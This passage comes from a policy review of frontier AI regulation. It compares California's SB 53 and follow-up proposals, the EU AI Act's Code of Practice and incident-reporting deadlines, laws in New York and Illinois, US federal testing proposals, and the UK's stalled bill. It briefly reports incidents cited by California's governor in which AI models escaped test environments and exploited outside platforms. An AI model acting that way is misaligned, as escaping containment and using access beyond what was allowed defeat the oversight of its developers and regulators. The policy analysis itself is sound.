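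This matters for the paper because reporting was its clearest example of a duty that lawmakers could already make specific. They can list what a report should contain, but they also have to define what triggers one, and California's definition missed a kind of incident that the state's lawmakers should have wanted to hear about. Triggers have also been hard to define for cyberattacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting them that still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. A broader trigger, such as any unauthorised access to an outside system, would have covered the Hugging Face hack but also led to more trivial reports.

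SB 53 is also hard to update. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send annual recommendations to the legislature. This leaves decisions about a fast-changing requirement to the legislature, which would be the slowest body to act according to "From Principles to Rules". New bills in California usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators agree to act sooner (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

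The most detailed study of how California should implement the law is more favourable. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) see SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but those that wait leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. Two of the study's writers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, as does Anderljung, but the study traces this approach to the California Report.

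Singer and colleagues leave several important questions to implementation, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They think California needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Their defence of the law depends on both, because the law exists largely to produce evidence and works poorly if the state doesn't receive it or has nobody who can assess it.

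The state has slowly started to build that capacity. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. According to Moses, the criteria that verifiers must meet are due by May 2027, and the registry starts in 2029. News From The States reported in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that lawmakers were still learning what evaluators do.

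Pressure for stricter law has grown faster. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, released in November, the state would set baseline standards for developers, require independent testing throughout development, and gain the power to order a dangerous model's shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors. A further bill, the Assure Act, would put outside auditors inside the largest AI companies, Washenko reported on 7 December in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

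These are still proposals, but within a year California has moved towards the rules that the paper placed later in its sequence. Schuett and colleagues expected rules to follow once best practices had emerged and regulators knew more, whereas the governor's office cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited outside platforms. If accidents determine when the state acts, it may have to write standards before anyone has settled what they should contain. However, officials need less knowledge to use some of the proposed powers than others. For example, they can require a working shutdown procedure without agreeing on how to measure a model's capacity for deception.

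### The European Union

The EU has come closer to the paper's design. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Unlike SB 53, the Act places general duties on developers that the regulator can use to judge whether a company's own framework is good enough.

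The detail is in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, then assessed it as adequate, according to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026). Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

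Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, defines its own risk levels and decides in advance which it will accept. Before it puts a model on the market, it must explain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to making a safety case. The code is much more prescriptive about incidents. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. The breach category includes cyberattacks, so a hack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count.

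The EU therefore has both general duties and fairly specific reporting rules, as Schuett and colleagues suggested. The code also goes into more detail on testing than they advised, including how to draw out a model's full capabilities and when to bring in independent evaluators. But developers can depart from the code if they have another adequate way to comply, so the extra detail is less likely to lock them into a poor method.

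The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are far stronger than California's. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff to use them well. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but many worked on innovation and other parts of AI policy. The powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge whether the office will reject a large developer's safety case.

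### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's law after amendments. Its main duties begin in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

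Unlike the other two states' laws, Illinois's requires large developers to undergo independent audits. It also requires them to give monthly updates to employees who report concerns anonymously. The three laws are otherwise nearly identical, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. An audit can show whether a company follows its own framework, but without a separate standard for the framework itself, a company with a weak one could still pass.

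The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' approach with an argument similar to the paper's, that transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This supports a cautious start but is a weaker argument for stopping at transparency, since a supervisor could apply a general duty of care without a detailed rulebook.

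In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for the federal government to go much further. The group says that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law or proposal requires a developer's practices to be adequate. (The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks is an exception, at least on paper.) The group wants mandatory government standards, evaluation before release, and a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous model. Under its plan, the government could ask the courts to halt a model's development or use.

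Their demand for clear rules is most convincing on the procedure for stopping a release. In June 2026 federal officials in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models, and they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a de facto licensing scheme. A statute could specify who makes such a decision, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal, even while the science of testing remains immature. Schuett and colleagues left the question of enforcement open, so a rule of this kind could work alongside general safety duties. Detailed technical standards are harder to defend now, because the government lacks the expertise they would require.

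Industry proposals would impose fewer requirements at first. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and would become a condition of releasing a model in the US once the process had been shown to work. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same template.

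If testing were voluntary at first, the testers could learn before companies depended on their verdicts, but during that period the public would be relying on the goodwill of the least cautious developer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* also warns about the funding, comparing it to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 crisis. It proposes paying for safety specifications entirely with money from outside the industry. It also identifies people who can test frontier models as the scarcest resource, since private companies employ most of them.

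Compulsory testing has the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal to require an evaluation before each release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that grew out of the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, the requirement would only delay the release briefly.

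### The United Kingdom

Britain, by contrast, has more technical expertise than most governments, thanks to AISI, but no frontier AI law for that expertise to support. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would "test AI long before we regulate", and by July the government still had not introduced a bill. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing investment, particularly from the US.

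Supporters of a bill disagree about how specific it should be. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues for a clear law with predictable rules, which would make compliance easier and help economic growth. It also says the law could lead to a "London Effect", in which companies and governments abroad copy British requirements. Precise rules would be easier to copy than a regulator's case-by-case judgements. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that Britain has the market power for this and expect the EU to have more influence. They would keep the duties general and align them with the Seoul commitments and the EU's requirements, so that companies could meet a high standard largely through work they already do.
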